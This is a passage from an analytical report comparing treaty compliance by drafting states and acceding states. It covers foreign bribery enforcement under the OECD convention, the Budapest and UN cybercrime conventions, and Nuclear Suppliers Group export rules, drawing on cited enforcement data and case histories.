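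The number of active enforcers rose from four in 2014 to seven in 2018, then fell to four in 2020 and two in 2022 (Dell 2024, *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25*). The four in 2020 were Britain, Switzerland, the United States and Israel, which acceded in 2009. Germany, Japan and the other drafting states ranked lower. Israel and Britain both dropped to moderate in 2022, and only Latvia and Peru improved that year.

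The Baltic states scored lower in the 2020 ratings, with 7 points for Estonia, 6 for Latvia and 3 for Lithuania, compared with 38 for Israel. All three fell in the "limited" category, as Transparency International Lithuania noted. Lithuania had opened investigations but had not taken the main ones to court. One lacked evidence, and in another a suspect still had legal immunity. A small prosecution service can run into both problems even when it acts in good faith.

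### American prosecutors and other people's companies

Much of the drafting states' enforcement may be partly due to pressure from the United States. American bribery law covers many foreign companies, such as those that list shares in New York, and the United States has used it against companies from several other drafting states. Governments that had signed a treaty against the same conduct had little ground to object.

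Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether American cases prompted enforcement elsewhere. They followed countries over time and recorded when American prosecutors first acted against conduct connected with each country. Countries that had experienced an American intervention were twenty times more likely to enforce their own foreign bribery rules. An American case can supply evidence that local prosecutors lack, and it can embarrass a government that has done nothing. It may also lead a government to prosecute so that it can collect the fine itself.

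The effect is probably less than twentyfold. American prosecutors are likely to target countries with many multinational companies and plenty of evidence, where local prosecutors would have had more to work with anyway. But even a much smaller effect would matter for the comparison between drafting and acceding states, because large exporters are the most likely to attract American attention and nearly all of them are drafting states. Some of the 23 drafting states with sanctions may therefore have enforced the convention because of American pressure rather than because they had helped write it.

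### The United States steps back

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 American law that had inspired the convention. According to its title, the order was meant to further "American Economic and National Security", an aim that is hard to reconcile with Article 5. Trump said that the law "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster", according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*. Critics have long complained that the law handicaps American companies while foreign rivals pay bribes, and the United States had wanted the convention for the same reason.

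New guidelines in June 2025 replaced the pause with narrower enforcement. Prosecutors now prioritise cases involving drug cartels and other criminal organisations, harm to identifiable American competitors, or national security sectors such as defence, according to Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*. They are to let foreign authorities handle some conduct that has only marginal connections to the United States. The priority on American competitors seems likely to tilt enforcement towards foreign companies, although an American company can also lose a contract because another American company paid a bribe.

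US enforcement against foreign bribery appears to have slowed in 2025, although a senior Justice Department official said that December that it "is not slowing down". The department brought seven actions that year, only two of them against companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, brought none. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026) found that the slow pace continued in the first quarter of 2026. But enforcement has not stopped. In March 2026 an oil industry consultant pleaded guilty over a bribery scheme in Mexico.

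Other parties raised concerns at the Working Group's March 2025 meeting, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. It also decided to send letters about Norway's and Spain's weak implementation. The United States' influence as a founder did not spare it from questions, but the questions do not seem to have changed American policy. Bonucci, a former legal director of the OECD, and Maia Daniel (2026) write in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* that the United States has since cut back both its caseload and its engagement with the Working Group.

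This counts against the idea that states look after rules they helped to write. No state had done more than the United States to bring the convention about, and none had a stronger enforcement record. When an American government decided that the law cost too much, the country's role in writing the convention did not hold it back, and no other party could make it reconsider. The episode fits the view that powerful drafting states comply as long as they see an advantage in it. The long American record before 2025 also owed a great deal to the country's own earlier law.

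France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have taken over some of the work. In March 2025 their prosecutors announced a joint taskforce, which gives them no shared powers and has so far been more a framework for cooperation than a source of cases. France settled a case in late 2025 in coordination with Estonia and Ukraine, and in May 2026 Britain agreed its first foreign bribery settlement of that kind in five years. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026) reports that American prosecutors declined to prosecute Balt USA because it had agreed to settle with France, which fined it about 1.8 million euros. The three taskforce countries all drafted the convention. Estonia had no sanction of its own in the 2022 table, but it took part in the French settlement within a few years.

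### The next states to join

By the end of 2024, 16 of the 46 parties had not reported any sanction for foreign bribery, according to the OECD. Criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year after that, though sanctions against companies grew. Mexico, a drafting state with nearly 2 per cent of world exports, had no foreign bribery investigation under way in March 2025.

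Countries are still seeking to join despite the weaker enforcement. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally applied to accede in 2025, and Ukraine joined the Working Group that December and is now acceding. Saudi Arabia holds participant status until the end of 2026, when the Working Group's chair expects it to apply. These countries would face a weaker threat of US prosecution than earlier joiners did, so more will depend on their own prosecutors and on peer review.

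The Working Group is now designing Phase 5 of its reviews and consulted companies, lawyers and campaigners in June 2026 (OECD 2026). Bonucci and Maia Daniel argue that the new phase should judge each party by what it is doing now, because an established enforcer can retreat quickly and a lighter review would miss it. They also want regular information from outside governments, since a country's own statistics are least reliable when it has stopped enforcing. Both changes would expose lapses by drafting states as readily as those by newcomers.

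Indonesia and Thailand would also improve the evidence. Both export far more than most of the states that have acceded so far, so their prosecutors should have more bribery to find. If either still has no case after ten years as a party, lack of opportunity will be a much less convincing explanation than it is for Estonia or Costa Rica.

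## Cybercrime: what later parties enact and what they use

States that acceded to the Budapest Convention have implemented it in law about as well as the states that drafted it. The parties have reviewed one another's laws paragraph by paragraph, but there seems to be no public count of each country's use of them. The evidence is therefore mostly about legislation, unlike the evidence on foreign bribery, where the OECD counts enforcement cases.

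### Who wrote the convention and how others join

The members of the Council of Europe negotiated the convention with four non-member states (Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States), according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

Three of the negotiating states had not become parties by July 2026, almost 25 years after the convention opened for signature. Ireland and South Africa had signed but not ratified it. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, helped prepare the text but never signed it. Comparing only parties leaves out these three states, which makes the drafting states look slightly better.

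Of the 82 parties, 45 are members of the Council of Europe, three are non-members that negotiated the convention and then ratified it, and the other 34 acceded. Four of the members joined the Council after the negotiations had ended: Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2002, Serbia in 2003, Monaco in 2004 and Montenegro in 2007. Strictly, they belong with the acceding states, even though they signed and ratified. Armenia and Azerbaijan are borderline because they became members only in January 2001, when the talks were nearly over. The comparisons below first count every member as a drafting state, then move those four to the acceding group.

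Before the parties invite a government to accede, it needs a law, or at least a draft, showing that it has implemented the convention or is likely to. This condition is lighter than those EU candidates faced, because a draft is enough and no step in the procedure tests whether the police or the courts can use the law.

An invitation to join the convention doesn't commit a government to anything either. Thirteen states held invitations in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe, and Trinidad and Tobago's was due to lapse that October.

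### Searching a computer

The best comparison comes from Article 19 of the convention, on searching for and seizing computer data. Older search laws let the police take away objects, such as a box of papers. With data, the police may need to copy a file and leave the machine, or the laptop on the desk may open onto a server in another city. Article 19 therefore requires states to give investigators the power to search a computer, extend the search quickly to another computer in the same country, secure the data they find, and order someone who knows the system to help them. Its fifth paragraph makes these powers subject to safeguards.

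In December 2022 the committee of parties that oversees the convention sent every party a questionnaire on these powers. The Council of Europe's *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention* (2024) gives the results for 74 of the 75 states that were parties by then. Tunisia's answers were incomplete, so the committee could not assess it.

Six of the 48 parties on the negotiating side had a gap, meaning the committee marked a paragraph as not implemented or only partly in line. Cyprus, Greece and Romania had no power to order a knowledgeable person to help. Albania, Andorra and Latvia fell short of Article 14, which extends the powers to every kind of crime. Two of the 27 acceding states, Cameroon and Israel, also had gaps. Three more acceding states had no complete result, because the committee was waiting for clarifications from Kiribati and Nigeria and could not assess Tunisia. If all three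 had gaps, the acceding total would be five.

Thirteen per cent of the drafting states have a gap, compared with between 7 and 19 per cent of the acceding states. By Fisher's exact test, as for the bribery figures, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 13 and 7 per cent about seven times in ten, and one as large as that between 13 and 19 per cent about half the time. Counting the four late members as acceding states makes little difference, since none of them had a gap. Six of the 44 drafting states then have a gap, as do two of the 31 acceding states, or five at worst.

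The committee's marks are generous, though. Article 19 requires parties to have the power to remove data from a computer or make them inaccessible. The police would need this power when, for example, they return a laptop that still holds images of child abuse. The committee found that most parties did not clearly have it, yet hardly any has a failing mark for that paragraph of the article. Many parties could also compel only one or two kinds of people to help with a search, such as staff at a business but not a suspect's flatmate, and most of them still passed. The two groups are therefore similar on a fairly easy test, but the marks would not reveal a difference in quality between the laws that passed.

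The committee also recorded whether each power comes from a general search law or from a provision written for computers. It prefers provisions written for computers, because a law about seizing "objects" may not cover everything an investigator needs to do with data. Six of the 27 acceding states (Cabo Verde, Fiji, Mauritius, the Philippines, Senegal and Sierra Leone) had such provisions for all four powers, compared with six of the 48 states on the negotiating side. Six acceding states, including Chile and Peru, and seven on the negotiating side, including Denmark and Estonia, relied on general powers for all four.

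This complicates the argument that an agreement suits its drafters better than the states that join later. It may suit the drafters so well that they change little in their own laws. A country with a long-established criminal code can extend it to cover computers, with help from its judges, while a country writing its first cybercrime law can copy the convention.

Acceding states were more often late in answering the questionnaire. The committee asked parties that had missed the original deadline to reply by 31 August 2023. Of the 48 parties on the negotiating side, ten have replies dated after that, four of them by less than a week. Of the 20 acceding states that were parties by then, eight have late replies, all by at least two months. Small ministries probably explain much of this, although the British reply is dated June 2024, nine months after the deadline.

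### Promises that parties may decline

The convention has two protocols, which are additional agreements that its parties may choose to join. The second, on electronic evidence, opened for signature in May 2022. A fraud victim may live in Peru while the company that holds the fraudster's account details is in California, and a request sent through both governments can take too long. Under the protocol, investigators can order a company abroad to reveal who holds an account, get help faster in emergencies and set up joint teams with other countries.

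The first protocol, from 2003, requires parties to outlaw racist and xenophobic material distributed through computers. The table uses the Council of Europe's lists from the summer of 2026. The left two columns count every Council of Europe member as a drafting state, and the right two move the four late members out of that group.

| | Drafting states | Acceding states | Drafting, four moved | Acceding, four moved |
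|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the First Protocol | 33 of 48 | 5 of 34 | 29 of 44 | 9 of 38 |
| Signed the Second Protocol | 38 of 48 | 14 of 34 | 35 of 44 | 17 of 38 |
| Signed the Second Protocol, without states that acceded from December 2023 | 38 of 48 | 12 of 20 | 35 of 44 | 15 of 24 |
| Ratified the Second Protocol | 3 of 48 | 1 of 34 | 2 of 44 | 2 of 38 |

The Second Protocol has been signed by 79 per cent of drafting states and 41 per cent of acceding states. But 14 of the 34 acceding states joined the convention between December 2023 and May 2026, and only two of those, Fiji and Sierra Leone, have signed. Without those 14, the share of acceding states that have signed rises to 60 per cent. Chance would produce a gap the size of the remaining one about one time in seven.

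The Second Protocol is also a poor test of whether authorship matters, because many of the acceding states could take part in negotiating it. According to the Council of Europe, a state that joins can help negotiate later instruments even if it had no say in the original treaty. Of the 20 longer-standing acceding states, all but Brazil and Nigeria were parties to the original treaty when the Council of Europe adopted the protocol in November 2021. Twelve of those 18 have signed the protocol, while Brazil and Nigeria, which joined the treaty in 2022, have not.

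Wealth does not explain the remaining gap very well, since Australia and Israel have not signed either, and neither have Denmark, Poland and Switzerland among the drafting states. Elsig and Milewicz found that states with more diplomats sign more treaties, which may explain some of the gap, because a small foreign ministry has fewer people to deal with an optional text.

Ratification has been slow for everyone. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists four ratifications in four years, one short of the five the protocol needs to take effect. Japan, Serbia and Hungary ratified first, followed in April 2026 by Costa Rica, which acceded to the convention. Germany, Britain and the United States had not yet ratified. Between 30 and 40 countries were changing their laws to fit the protocol at the end of 2025, so the ranking may look different in a few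 years.

Only three of the 20 longer-standing acceding states have joined the First Protocol. It has been open since January 2003, so lack of time cannot explain the gap. But the United States, Britain and Japan, which all helped write the convention, never signed the protocol. It restricts speech and appeals mainly to continental European governments that already had laws against racist propaganda. Declining an optional protocol breaks no promise, so these figures reflect governments' preferences more than their compliance.

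### Having the powers and using them

The Article 19 assessment shows which laws exist, so a country can pass it without ever having searched a computer. Its conclusions contain only general evidence on use. A number of parties told the committee that their authorities rarely or never used some of the powers, even where the law provided them. The committee suggested that inexperience and a lack of training might be part of the reason. It didn't name these parties in its conclusions, so we can't tell from them whether most were acceding states.

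Countries can also use powers that their laws do not explicitly provide for. Some had no explicit rule on extending a search to a second computer, but their investigators had done it anyway or their courts had accepted it. Counting only enacted laws would make these countries look less compliant than they are.

Cybercrime enforcement has poor results everywhere. The Council of Europe says that only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to court decisions, partly because the evidence is often on servers in other countries. A low number of prosecutions in an acceding state would therefore be weak evidence that its government had joined for show, particularly if the offenders lived abroad.

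The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) covers all 193 members of the United Nations, whether or not they joined the convention. By December 2025, 134 had most of the convention's offences in their criminal law, up from 70 in January 2013. Only 104 had specific powers for investigators broadly in place, up from 50. Governments find it easier to ban hacking than to write rules for investigating it. The survey mentions draft laws that stayed pending for years, laws without the regulations needed to apply them, and governments that were wary of adopting powers their officials could not use.

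The next table compares regions. A state counts as linked to the convention if it was a party, had signed or held an invitation.

| Region | States | Linked, 2013 | Linked, 2025 | Investigative powers, 2013 | Investigative powers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 18 | 5 | 27 |
| Americas | 35 | 8 | 18 | 5 | 19 |
| Asia | 42 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Europe | 48 | 43 | 46 | 31 | 37 |
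| Oceania | 14 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Laws improved most where the most states moved towards the convention. In Africa 15 more states became linked to it and 22 more acquired the powers, compared with six and four in Asia. These increases are not proof that joining changes the law, because a state needs at least a draft law before it can be invited, so in many cases the reform probably came first. At least nine African states had the powers without any link to the convention. At least nine European states had a link without having specific powers broadly in place, although nearly all the linked states in Europe helped write the text. Many of those without specific powers probably rely on general search laws, as Denmark does.

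Training is the other possible explanation. The Council of Europe runs a cybercrime office in Romania that helps governments draft laws and trains police, prosecutors and judges. States that have asked to accede can become priority countries for this help. The Article 19 committee found that a considerable number of parties had passed suitable laws after receiving it. Chayes and Chayes would expect this result. But the Council is reporting on its own programme, and a government that asks for help with a law has usually already decided to pass one.

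It would also be hard to find a comparison group, since 186 of the 193 states had taken part in some Council of Europe activity on cybercrime by the end of 2025. A better test would compare how often police in similar countries used a power before and after their training, but that would require collecting the numbers.

Some governments use their cybercrime laws often, but against critics. The convention sets minimum requirements, and governments can add other offences. The Philippines put online libel into its cybercrime law in 2012 and acceded to the convention in 2018. Two years later, a Manila court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of online libel. Tunisia introduced prison sentences for spreading false news online in September 2022 and acceded 18 months later. Neither libel nor false news is an offence under the convention. The convention's entry condition kept neither country out,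 which is unsurprising because the procedure checks for offences that a law should contain, not for those it shouldn't.

Drafting states have passed similar laws. Türkiye, a member of the Council of Europe since 1949, made spreading false information a crime in October 2022. Every party reported to the Article 19 assessment that its domestic law limits the search powers, and the assessment found no problems with safeguards in either Türkiye or the Philippines.

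### Two states that refused

India objects to the Budapest Convention partly because it had no part in the drafting. It also objects to Article 32(b), which lets investigators in one country obtain data stored in another with the lawful and voluntary consent of someone entitled to disclose it. According to EU Cyber Direct, India regards the treaty as discriminatory. India has argued that the rules on legal assistance do not firmly commit states to cooperate.

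Yet India wrote much of the convention into its own law. The Internet Democracy Project's *India and the Budapest Convention* describes this as one of the big outcomes of India's 2008 changes to its Information Technology Act. So resentment at being left out kept India from accepting the duty to help other parties with their investigations and from submitting to their assessments, but not from adopting the rules. A comparison of members' laws misses this effect, as it would have missed Brazil's objections before Brazil joined.

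Russia's case is harder to reconcile with the idea that states are more loyal to treaties they helped write. It took part in the drafting between 1997 and 2001, but Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* calls it the only Council of Europe member that never signed. Its stated objection was also to Article 32, which it saw as a threat to its sovereignty. Alexander Seger, formerly the executive secretary of the convention's committee, points out in Just Security that ministers had agreed the provision at a G8 meeting in Moscow in October 1999. He believes Russia really stayed out because most parties did not share its wish for state control over information, and because it had little interest in effective cooperation. Seger spent years defending the convention against Russian criticism, so he is hardly neutral, but the sequence of events supports his first point.

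Russia then set out to replace the convention with one written at the United Nations. It circulated a draft in 2017, and in December 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution to begin work on a treaty. India voted in favour. Brazil abstained, according to EU Cyber Direct, and became a party to the Budapest Convention in 2022, during the UN negotiations.

### A treaty that every state could help write

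Every member of the United Nations could take part in negotiating the new United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, so the negotiations come close to an experiment in what happens when India's objection is removed. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime had 72 signatories on the day it opened for signature, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*, and 82 by the middle of September 2026. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported 96 on 4 December 2026. Only three states had ratified it: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

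The UN cybercrime convention's three ratifications in 13 months are not unusually slow. Thirty states signed the Budapest Convention on its opening day in November 2001, but only Albania and Croatia had ratified it 13 months later. It took effect in July 2004 because it needed only five ratifications. Going by these early figures, opening the drafting of the UN convention to all states brought in about three times as many signatures but hardly any more ratifications. More states could still ratify it. The UN convention against corruption, on which the cybercrime negotiators drew, took effect two years after it opened and has 189 parties, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. A treaty of this kind can reach near-universal membership, but that doesn't show whether its members comply.

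States that took part in the negotiations have not rushed to commit themselves. India spent five years negotiating the text, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026), but had not signed it when that article appeared. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, signed on 25 September 2026, 11 months after the convention opened for signature, according to Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026). Indonesia also signed that month. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urged it to ratify a treaty that it had helped to write. Ireland and South Africa signed on the first day in Hanoi, but they still had not ratified the cybercrime treaty they helped write a generation earlier. Viet Nam has been urging other governments to move faster, according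 to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026).

The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026. After that, a state that has not signed can join only by acceding, even if it took part in every negotiating session.

The three states that did ratify all exempted themselves from parts of the treaty, as recorded in Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, the Dutch government's register entry for it. All three refused to let other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Azerbaijan also narrowed several offences, for instance by requiring serious harm, as the treaty allows. Viet Nam declared that the convention would have no direct effect in its courts. Qatar rejected three whole articles as contrary to Islamic law, its national legislation and its values. They cover child sexual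 abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

States that write a treaty should need fewer exemptions than states that join later if the text suits its writers, but a text written by nearly 200 states cannot suit them all. The early ratifiers also fit Hathaway's argument that governments join readily when they expect joining to place little burden on them, though three states are too few to show a pattern.

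Seger writes that the new treaty's negotiators copied its core provisions on offences, investigative powers and cooperation from the Budapest Convention, and that a coalition made up mostly of states aligned with that convention largely determined the outcome. The negotiators rejected most of Russia's proposals. India and Russia therefore took part in negotiating a treaty whose rules were mostly the ones they had refused to join. India signed anyway, which suggests that taking part mattered to it in its own right. But India had also objected to Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, and its signature doesn't show which complaint mattered more.

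Russia, whose efforts led to the treaty, signed it on the opening day but is still unhappy with it. Meduza reported that the Russian government planned to submit the text to parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify it with reservations. An official Russian text on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh describes a draft law under which Russian companies would preserve data at the request of foreign authorities but could not answer requests sent to them directly from abroad.

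The same text leaves open whether the UN convention will discourage states from joining the Budapest Convention, but so far it has not. The Budapest Convention gained 16 parties between May 2022 and May 2026, none of which had negotiated it. Seger credits the Second Protocol and the attention that the UN talks drew to the Budapest Convention. By the end of July 2026, 38 of the 80 states that had signed the UN convention were already parties to the Budapest Convention. The UN convention adds most for the other 42, which include China, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

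The states that wrote the UN Cybercrime Convention are already arguing about an addition to it. As part of the compromise that got the convention adopted, the General Assembly agreed to negotiate a protocol on further offences, and a meeting in January 2027 will consider how to proceed. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the proposals. Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed through computers. China would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone creates a new offence.

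The governments have also failed to agree on how far campaign groups and other outsiders may take part in the meetings of the parties. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in a particular country. Reviews of compliance depend heavily on outside complaints, as the EU's experience with unenforced employment law showed, so such a rule would make it harder to tell which parties use their new powers properly.

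## Nuclear export controls: whether the founders keep their own rules

The governments that wrote the nuclear export rules include most of the world's big nuclear sellers, so they have had more chances than other states to break them. The best-known disputes involve France, West Germany, Russia, the United States and China, and of these only China joined after the others had written the first rules. Smaller states that joined later rarely appear in these disputes, and three of them led the resistance when the largest suppliers wanted to relax a rule for India.

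### Two groups of sellers

The rules grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. All members except the five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members may sell nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a state without such weapons only under safeguards, which are inspections and record checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty did not define this equipment.

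Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to define which nuclear exports require safeguards. The group became known as the Zangger Committee after its chair, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. Its papers, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), give a commercial aim as well as a security one. The members wanted common conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition", so that no seller could win orders by asking for weaker safeguards. The committee's "trigger list" includes reactors, fuel plants and heavy water, and anything on it must be sold under safeguards. A buyer outside the NPT must also promise not to use the goods for explosives and to pass them on only under the same conditions. The committee now has 39 members and last amended its list in November 2025.

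The Nuclear Suppliers Group went further. It formed after India, which had never joined the NPT, set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium made in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. The seven founders, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan, met in London the following year. France was not yet a party to the NPT, so it could join this group, which was outside the treaty, but not the Zangger Committee. Fifteen governments had joined the talks by the time the guidelines came out in 1978, and these are the states that drafted the original text.

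The guidelines tell sellers to obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government that it will not use the goods for explosives, will accept safeguards and will protect the material from theft. Sellers should also show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technologies, which can produce material for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

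In 1992 the members adopted the rule behind most of the later disputes. Until then, a buyer had to accept inspection only of what it imported. Now a buyer that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state has to accept "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all its nuclear activities. India and Pakistan refused, because both had secret military programmes to protect. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a guide by an American non-proliferation organisation, lists two exceptions to the rule. A member may supply what an existing plant needs to run safely, and it may honour agreements or contracts made by 3 April 1992.

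The Zangger Committee decided early on that its decisions would not legally bind its members, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group works the same way. Each government alone decides whether to license a sale. The group defends this arrangement by arguing that the NPT itself places the duty on each state separately. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale of dual-use goods, and a member should consult the refusing government before approving a similar sale. But the group has no inspectors or penalties, and no court or other body that can rule on whether a member has broken the guidelines.

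### Members and adherents

A government becomes a member only if every existing member agrees. Since 2001 the members have considered five factors, including whether the applicant can supply listed goods, has a working export law and complies with the NPT or a similar treaty. They can still admit an applicant that does not meet one of them. The founders did not have to meet any of the five, and France would have struggled to meet the one on treaties.

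Adherents promise to follow the same guidelines but have no vote on them. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) lists six adherents, which are India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. All but Israel and the Emirates have applied for membership and are still waiting. Many more governments use the group's work without declaring adherence. The group's chair reported in 2015 that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists, which also help them meet Resolution 1540.

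The consensus rule has made admission subject to bargaining. India and Pakistan both applied in 2016. China objected to admitting India while India remained outside the NPT. Mark Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear trade, reports in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) that China had also linked the question to its own exclusion from a separate group that controls missile technology, where the United States opposed its membership. He based his account partly on conversations with officials from member governments.

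### What restraint meant to France and West Germany

Two founders were selling the most sensitive technology while they negotiated the guidelines. A French company signed a contract in 1974 to build a reprocessing plant for Pakistan, and the French government approved an agreement on it in 1976. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Neither Pakistan nor Brazil belonged to the NPT.

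The United States objected to both deals. The sellers answered that IAEA safeguards would cover the plants and that they had already committed to the sales. Neither sale broke a written rule, since the guidelines did not yet exist. But France and West Germany also resisted a stricter text in London, and the final guidelines asked suppliers to show restraint in such sales without banning them. The negotiators clearly produced a rule that their own governments could accept.

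Both governments then partly gave way. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977, but both left their existing deals in place. France withdrew from the Pakistani project in 1978 under American pressure. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil, though fifty years later Brazil had finished only one of the planned reactors.

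West Germany's weak enforcement probably did more damage than its official sales policy. Hibbs describes a West German trader who sent Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan by giving false information about the final buyer. Officials in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union, were also shipping heavy water in amounts just below the 1,000 kilograms that would have triggered controls. The Soviet government cracked down on them, and the United States pressed West Germany to close the gaps in its export law. Iraq's purchases from West German and American suppliers later helped prompt the dual-use list of 1992.

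### Russia's sales to India

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's place in the group and was a member when the group adopted the full-scope rule. It still went ahead with a plan to build power reactors in India, which kept much of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors. Russia argued that a 1988 Soviet-Indian agreement covered the sale. The United States asked for evidence that this agreement included a contract for the reactors, but Russia never supplied it, according to Hibbs.

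Russia's position on the reactors had some basis. As NTI summarises it, the exception covers "agreements or contracts", and the 1988 document was an agreement. But if a general promise of cooperation is enough, any member that has an old treaty with a customer can keep selling it new reactors for decades, and the rule would do very little to restrict the customers it was aimed at.

The fuel sale was harder to defend. In January 2001 Russia shipped uranium fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, citing the safety exception. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, 32 of the 34 members had declared beforehand that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. An operator can shut down a reactor that runs out of fuel, so it is hard to see why safety required the sale.

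The other members could not stop the shipment, but their objections may have had some effect, since Russia suspended supplies in 2004. In 2006 Russia used the safety argument again and shipped more fuel, and few members objected. By then the United States was negotiating its own nuclear deal with India.

Some of the officials and observers Hibbs cites think Russia was following a precedent the United States and France had set in the 1980s, when France took over supplying Tarapur after the United States stopped. The comparison is a little unfair to France, because the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards at the time, so the French supply broke no rule.

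### China's reactors at Chashma

China joined in 2004, having already sold Pakistan two reactors for a site at Chashma in Punjab. It told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for both and did not mention any plans for more. In 2006, however, Pakistani officials said that China intended to sell more reactors but would not announce the sales until India and the United States had approved their agreement.

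In 2010 China announced a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma. Like Russia, it claimed without offering evidence that an earlier agreement with the buyer covered them. The United States has formally disputed this since 2010, but Hibbs found that the group as a whole had stopped pursuing the matter at its meetings. China went on to build larger reactors at Karachi. Hibbs wrote in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2024) that China was still exporting nuclear power plants to Pakistan and still claiming that all the agreements predated 1992.

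China is the clearest example of a late joiner that does not keep the rules. One official told Hibbs that China may feel that others made the rules and may try to change them in its favour. But Russia helped write the rule, and its conduct in India looks much like China's at Chashma, including the excuse. China also had reasons to sell that had nothing to do with who wrote the rules. Its state nuclear company wanted to show foreign customers that it could build reactors abroad, and Pakistan offered China's navy access to a port on the Arabian Sea.

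### An exemption for India

In 2005 the United States and India announced that they would negotiate an agreement on civil nuclear trade. The full-scope rule, which the United States had persuaded the group to adopt in 1992, blocked such trade. The American government asked the other members to change the rule rather than selling first and offering an excuse later.

American officials first considered criteria for an exemption that other states could have met as well as India. The United States, France and Russia, all hoping to sell reactors to India, then insisted on an exemption for India alone. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to the IAEA, keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's guidelines. Several members still objected, and the United States put diplomatic pressure on them. The group approved the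 exemption by consensus in September 2008.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were the most prominent critics. None of them has nuclear power stations or helped write the 1978 guidelines. They argued that the exemption rewarded a state that had refused to join the NPT. Officials from the main suppliers replied that the group could not work well in the long run if it left out states with nuclear weapons. The critics had less at stake commercially, which made the rule easier for them to defend. Still, if states were more loyal to rules they had written, the resistance should have come from the founders.

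India's exemption did not breach the guidelines, because all the members agreed to it, but it shows how much influence matters in deciding who gets one. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not receive it. China had urged the group not to discriminate between the two countries, and it later sold Pakistan reactors for the Chashma site.

The commercial rewards have so far been small. The American company Westinghouse outlined a deal for six reactors that might have been worth more than $20 billion. By late 2024 neither that project nor a French one had started, and officials from the countries involved mainly blamed India's rules on liability for accidents.

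### Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and China

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group between 1994 and 1996. All three had run nuclear programmes that they kept partly or wholly from inspectors, and South Africa had built six bombs and then dismantled them. All three had also been targets of export controls, so they had more reason than most states to resent the rules.

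Argentina's and South Africa's nuclear exports have caused few public disputes. Argentina called off a sale of fuel-making equipment to Iran in the early 1990s under American pressure, before it became a member. It has since sold research reactors to Egypt and Australia, both of which accept full-scope safeguards. In 2004, South African police found that a local engineering firm was building equipment for Libya's secret enrichment programme as part of A. Q. Khan's network. Courts convicted two men but suspended their sentences. South Africa failed to prevent the work but did prosecute it, and Khan also had suppliers in founding states such as West Germany.

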